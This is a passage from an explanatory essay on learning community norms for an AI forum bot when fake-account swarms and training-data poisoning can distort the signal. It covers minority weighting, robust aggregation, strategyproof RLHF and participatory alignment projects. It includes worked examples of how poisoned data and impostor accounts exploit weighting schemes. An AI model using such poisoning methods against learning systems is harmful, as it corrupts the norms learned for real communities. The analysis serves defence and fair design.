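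This would be a particular problem for bridging algorithms. Selvam and colleagues showed that an attacker needs accounts whose histories suggest opposing viewpoints, and Schroeder and colleagues say swarms can maintain different personalities over a long period. Neither group has demonstrated a swarm defeating the full Community Notes system, but agreement between accounts with opposing views is a reliable defence only if the accounts belong to different people.

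Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming* (2026), a release from the University of British Columbia, says that large-scale swarms have "not yet been fully realized". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms' full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched". It considers joint human and AI operations more likely in the near term, with AI supplying the volume and people supplying local knowledge and judgement.

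Past campaigns suggest that large numbers of posts may not persuade people. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But a post that no human reads can still influence a learning system if it enters the training set and the developer infers norms by counting posts.

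If a fabricated consensus persuades people, deleting the fake accounts will not fully undo its effect. Suppose that 200 fake accounts join the weight-loss forum and write gentle replies, and that 100 members of group A start writing gentle replies because they think the forum has changed. The archive now receives 600 direct replies and 600 gentle ones each month. When the moderators delete everything the fake accounts wrote, 600 direct replies and 400 gentle ones remain. The share of direct replies has fallen from 70 to 60 per cent, and every remaining reply comes from a real member. Some of the 100 may sincerely prefer the gentle style by then, while others may still wrongly believe that most members prefer it.

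## Why protecting minorities and resisting manipulation can conflict

After a campaign of fake accounts, moderators may want a system that discounts any reply unlike the rest. In the invented weight-loss forum, many of those replies would come from group B, so the system could shut out B along with the impostors. Rules that give B more influence, however, also help anyone who impersonates B.

### How each remedy undermines the other

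In the earlier example month, group A left 630 visible replies and group B left 120, so B supplied 16 per cent of the signal despite having 30 per cent of the members. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each of A's replies 1.11 times and each of B's 2.5 times. Replies from a fake account posing as a member of B also get the weight of 2.5, so each counts 2.25 times as much as a reply from a fake member of A.

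Suppose an attacker wants gentle replies to draw level with direct ones. This takes 510 fake replies without weights, but only 160 with them. Part of that drop is legitimate, because the weights shrink the gap between the groups to its true size of 400. The rest happens because each fake reply also gets the weight of 2.5, so the attacker can close the gap with 160 replies instead of 400.

Suppose the developer drops the weights and instead discards the most unusual fifth of the 750 replies, or 150. If the gentle replies lie furthest from the rest, this rule deletes all 120 of them and 30 of A's replies, leaving 600 direct replies. It would also delete 120 fake replies if they were equally unusual.

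A compromise is to fix the groups' total weights at 700 and 300, so that extra accounts in B share its 300 instead of adding to it. The table shows the weighted share of gentle replies after 60 fake accounts add one reply each; the correct share is 30 per cent.

| What the fake accounts do | Fixed weight per reply | Fixed total per group |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as B, write gentle replies | 39% | 30% |
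| Pose as B, write direct replies | 26% | 20% |
| Pose as A, write gentle replies | 34% | 36% |
| Pose as A, write direct replies | 28% | 30% |

Fixing each group's total prevents anyone from inflating B's share, but makes it easier for impostors to take over that share by posing as members of B. B has only 120 visible replies, so 60 impostors posting one reply each would control a third of that share.

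### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Two forums could have identical archives even if 120 sincere people wrote the gentle replies in one and a single person wrote them from 120 fake accounts in the other. Any rule that uses only the archive must treat both forums alike. Keeping the replies would be wrong for the forum with fake accounts, discarding them would be wrong for the sincere one, and giving them half weight would be partly wrong for both.

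The developer therefore has to weigh one error against the other. If silencing a real minority does three times as much harm as admitting a fake one, the developer should keep the replies unless they are more than 75 per cent likely to be fake. The developer can't learn from the archive how harmful either error is, and may learn little from it about how likely the replies are to be fake.

Real manipulation campaigns usually leave some traces, such as accounts created on the same day, so the two forums are an extreme case. But sincere activism also comes in bursts, as Schroeder and colleagues noted, and careful manipulators leave fewer traces.

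The conflict also appears in experiments. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that do badly on rare kinds of pictures, such as water birds photographed on land. One remedy, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, assumes the pictures that model gets wrong belong to neglected groups, and gives them extra weight when training a second model. The researchers added poisoned pictures to the training data to see whether the method would pick those out too.

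| Kind of picture | Share given extra weight |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | 98.2–100% |
| Rarest group | 94.6–96.7% |
| Common groups | 4.8–9.8% |

In one case, the extra weight raised the attack's success rate from 0 to over 97 per cent. Defences against poisoning removed rare pictures along with poisoned ones, and in one case accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 55 to 41 per cent. Combining the two kinds of method did not remove the trade-off.

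The experiments used pictures rather than posts, and the researchers assumed an attacker who knew which groups were easiest to learn. The result also concerns methods that guess which examples belong to a minority. A developer with reliable group labels would not need to guess, but few forums have such labels.

Research has found similar problems in federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model by sending updates instead of their records. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that robust methods can filter out honest participants whose data are rare.

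A participant can be at risk because its updates are unusual, even if it is not small. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight ways of combining updates on three medical datasets, each divided among four to six hospitals or regions. Robust rules that ignored size gave less influence to whoever sent the most unusual updates. This was the smallest hospital in the heart-disease data, but larger contributors in the other two datasets. By analogy, B is vulnerable because it writes differently, and a group of 30 members who wrote like everyone else would be safe.

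Malkani also found that when the largest centre in a collection of skin images turned hostile, rules that counted every centre equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy because that centre's honest data were missing. The attack itself lowered accuracy by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. Excluding a contributor can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, even when the exclusion is justified.

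Filtering out unusual contributions doesn't reliably stop attackers either. *Fairis* (2026) points out that such defences miss attackers who stay within the normal range. A filter could delete all of B's replies and still admit an attacker who writes like A.

*FUSE* (2026) deals with training methods that deliberately enlarge the updates of badly served participants, which makes honest updates resemble attacks. It uses a small, trusted set of labelled data to tell the two apart, yet it still rejected up to 9.7 per cent of the honest updates that the enlargement was meant to help. The trusted data supplies information that the updates alone lack, but somebody has to decide whose labels to trust.

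### Limiting what one voter can do

Instead of looking for suspicious voters, a system can limit everyone's influence. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, designed a method for cases where each voter scores only a few of many items. An ordinary median is unsafe there, because one attacker can fully control the score of an item that nobody else has rated. Their regularised median chooses the score z that minimises

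z² / 2L + Σ |z − θ_n|, summed over everyone who scored the item

where θ_n is voter n's score and L is the most that one voter can shift the result. The sum alone would give the ordinary median, and the other term pulls the result towards zero when there are few voters. If n people all give an item a score of 1, the result is n × L, up to a maximum of 1.

When L is 0.1, three voters can raise an item's score only to 0.3, and it takes ten to reach 1. Suppose three members of B upvote a warning about a rare side effect that nobody else has experienced. The warning scores 0.3, the same as it would if the three were fake accounts.

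The full method, Mehestan, also adjusts for people who use the scale differently. Allouah and colleagues prove that it recovers a unanimous set of preferences once the number of voters per item exceeds

(8 / L) × (largest difference between items / smallest difference)²

If the largest difference is three times the smallest and L is 0.1, the formula gives 720 voters. Halving L to make the system safer doubles this to 1,440, which is more than the number of forum members. Fewer voters may be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number rather than a necessary one. In tests on synthetic data with 150 voters, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped considerably when some voters were malicious.

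The guarantee limits how far each voter can shift a score to L, so 200 attackers can together shift it by up to 200 × L. If L is 0.1, that is 20, which gives no protection on a scale from 0 to 1. The method therefore depends on preventing one person from voting many times.

### Removing the incentive to lie

Genuine members can also manipulate a vote by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier Borda count, with 650 members in A and 350 in B, the gentle reply beat the direct one by 1,350 points to 1,300. If 51 members of A falsely rank the third option, a bare link, above the gentle reply, the gentle reply's score falls to 1,299 and the direct reply wins. A voting rule that resisted this would protect B, so resisting manipulation and protecting minorities do not always conflict.

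A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, including MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group. It also proves that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of people giving feedback.

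The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies in the paper's setting that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed person or choose only between two fixed options. Following one person removes every incentive to lie, but it can be disastrous for everyone else. A forum with only two options avoids the worst of this because a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but the problem returns when the developer adds the link.

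Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. It estimates each person's reward function, takes the median of the estimates for each feature of a reply, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. A person's possible gain from lying shrinks as they supply more comparisons.

A median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far from the middle anyone's preference lies. This same property can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose each of the 700 members of A values directness at 0.1, a mild preference, while each of the 300 members of B values it at −1. The average is −0.23, which favours gentle replies, but the median is 0.1, which favours direct ones. The paper's proof that the method approaches the best total benefit relies on the median approaching the average as more people take part, which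 would never happen in this forum.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation and combining diverse preferences among the field's unsolved problems.

### Checking who belongs

To enforce one vote per person, a forum can require a phone number, a payment, an identity document or a recommendation from an existing member. All of these deter some real people. A woman who hides an eating disorder from her family may not want her name on any list of members.

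Suppose all 1,000 members vote honestly and 200 fake accounts vote for direct replies. Support for direct replies rises from 70 to 75 per cent. An identity check removes every fake account, but 5 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B refuse to take it. The vote is then 665 to 180, or 79 per cent for direct replies, so the check has distorted the result more than the attack did. With A's refusal rate unchanged, the check would reduce the distortion only if fewer than about 26 per cent of B refused.

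Some designs reveal less about voters. An outside service could confirm that each applicant is a separate person and issue her an anonymous voting token, so the forum never learns her name. But the forum can't give her vote a weight of 2.5 without knowing that she belongs to B. A token also doesn't stop a company from paying real people to vote.

### Requiring agreement, or avoiding a common decision

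Selvam and colleagues describe bridging algorithms as giving a low score to anything that only one narrow coalition supports. This limits the influence of a bloc of fake accounts with one viewpoint. But if all 300 members of B sincerely complained that blunt replies were driving people away, and A's members rejected the complaint, it would also get a low score.

This follows from the design, and it doesn't establish how often Community Notes hides minority concerns. Bridging could even help B if A's members prefer direct replies but also accept gentle ones. It could also let B block direct replies, so that the bot learns only from replies that both groups accept. Bridging is therefore better suited to rules that everyone must follow than to replies to one person.

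Letting each member choose the style of reply she receives avoids the conflict for individual replies. An attacker with 500 fake accounts can then change only the replies to those accounts, which nobody reads. B's members get gentle replies without needing extra weight, and nobody has to prove which group they belong to. The forum still needs common rules about what the bot must never recommend, such as a five-day fast, and members can't choose those individually.

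### Asking people directly

Several projects have asked people directly what AI systems should do, rather than inferring this from their behaviour. The projects differ in whom they invited and in whether the answers changed a model.

In STELA, a project published in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically under-represented groups in the United States. Participants considered examples of chatbot output and explained what they found acceptable. The project produced draft rules and an account of the participants' reasons, but not a retrained model.

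Collective Constitutional AI, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, trained a model on principles proposed by the public. About 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The resulting principles overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic already used. In Anthropic's tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on the company's, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one of the project's principles, about respecting disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

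Also in 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. The published results describe how participants' opinions changed. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to compare chatbot answers, then revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI itself decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

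In all of these projects, the organisers controlled who took part, which made it hard for crowds of fake accounts to join. But selection can leave small groups with little say. A representative sample of 1,000 includes only about ten members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. STELA gave such groups a much larger role, but researchers chose its four groups, so its results cannot show how common a view is. Collective Constitutional AI also favoured statements with support across opinion groups, so, as with bridging, a principle that mattered greatly to one group could fail because another rejected it.

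A poll in the weight-loss forum would have the same problems on a smaller scale. Suppose the forum has 1,000 real members and 200 fake accounts. If the moderators hold an open poll and 10 per cent of the real members vote, along with every fake account, the fake accounts cast two thirds of the votes.

The moderators could instead invite 300 accounts at random, which would typically include 250 real members and 50 fakes. If reminders persuade 60 per cent of the real members to answer, the fakes cast 50 of the 200 votes, or a quarter. Random selection doesn't remove the fakes, but the moderators can follow up with 300 people much more easily than with 1,200, and perhaps talk to some of them. Accounts created after the announcement cannot join.

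Uneven turnout and organised participation can therefore still affect the results when moderators ask people directly, but both are easier to measure because the moderators know whom they invited and how many replied. They can also invite B's members at a higher rate than others and then weight their answers down to B's true share, so a fake member of B gets no extra influence from the weighting.

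If each member judged five pairs, a panel of 100 could also supply the 500 labels that Galatolo and Beloucif's method needs. But a small panel is easier to manipulate, because someone would need only 10 seats to supply 50 of the labels.

### Who can agree on a community's behalf

Even a fair poll doesn't settle who has the authority to act on the result. Gerard and Volkova's conditions for deploying DGRO include consent, redress and a way to opt out where feasible, plus monitoring for drift and human oversight where the stakes are high.

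These conditions are sensible, but they would be hard to meet for the communities the method is meant to serve. Gerard and Volkova designed DGRO for communities without institutional backing or the means to label data, and these are the least likely to have a board, an appeals process or a paid moderator. Their research had an ethics board's approval and help from clinicians. A volunteer forum that adopts the method would have neither unless it arranged them itself.

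| Condition | What a volunteer forum could do | What it would struggle to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Announce the plan and hold an anonymous vote | Reach members who have left |
| Opt-out | Delete a member's replies from the reference pool | Remove their effect from the trained model without retraining it |
| Monitoring for drift | Count direct and gentle replies in 100 outputs a month | Reliably detect a change of only a few points |
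| Redress | Withdraw a harmful reply when someone reports it | Find anyone except the moderators to hear an appeal |
| Human oversight | Have a moderator approve each reply before it appears | Keep this up at night or after volunteers leave |

Consent is the hardest of these. A majority can decide that the forum will have a bot, but it cannot consent on behalf of a member who objects to the use of her posts about her illness. Members therefore need a way to opt out, but opting out can increase exclusion. If opt-outs remove 5 per cent of A's visible replies and 40 per cent of B's from the pool, B's share falls from 16 to 11 per cent. The developer should still respect those choices, and can use a poll to estimate what the remaining members of B want.

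Redress is difficult because the moderators would be judging complaints about a bot they chose. Two forums could agree to hear each other's appeals, which would require only time. Moderators could also set the bot to stop after six months unless members vote to keep it, so that nobody would have to organise a campaign to get rid of it.

Gerard and Volkova leave open whether cheaper alignment will empower under-resourced communities or make it easier to exploit their data. The outcome depends largely on who starts the project. Members who build a bot for their own forum can argue about it among themselves, but a company that trains a model on the forum's public archive may never tell them.

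A forum could protect B by requiring a majority of each group to approve the bot before it goes live. Fake members of B could then help to block it. But a veto is much safer than a weight of 2.5, because an attacker who gains control of it can only stop the bot from running, and members would go on answering one another as they do now.
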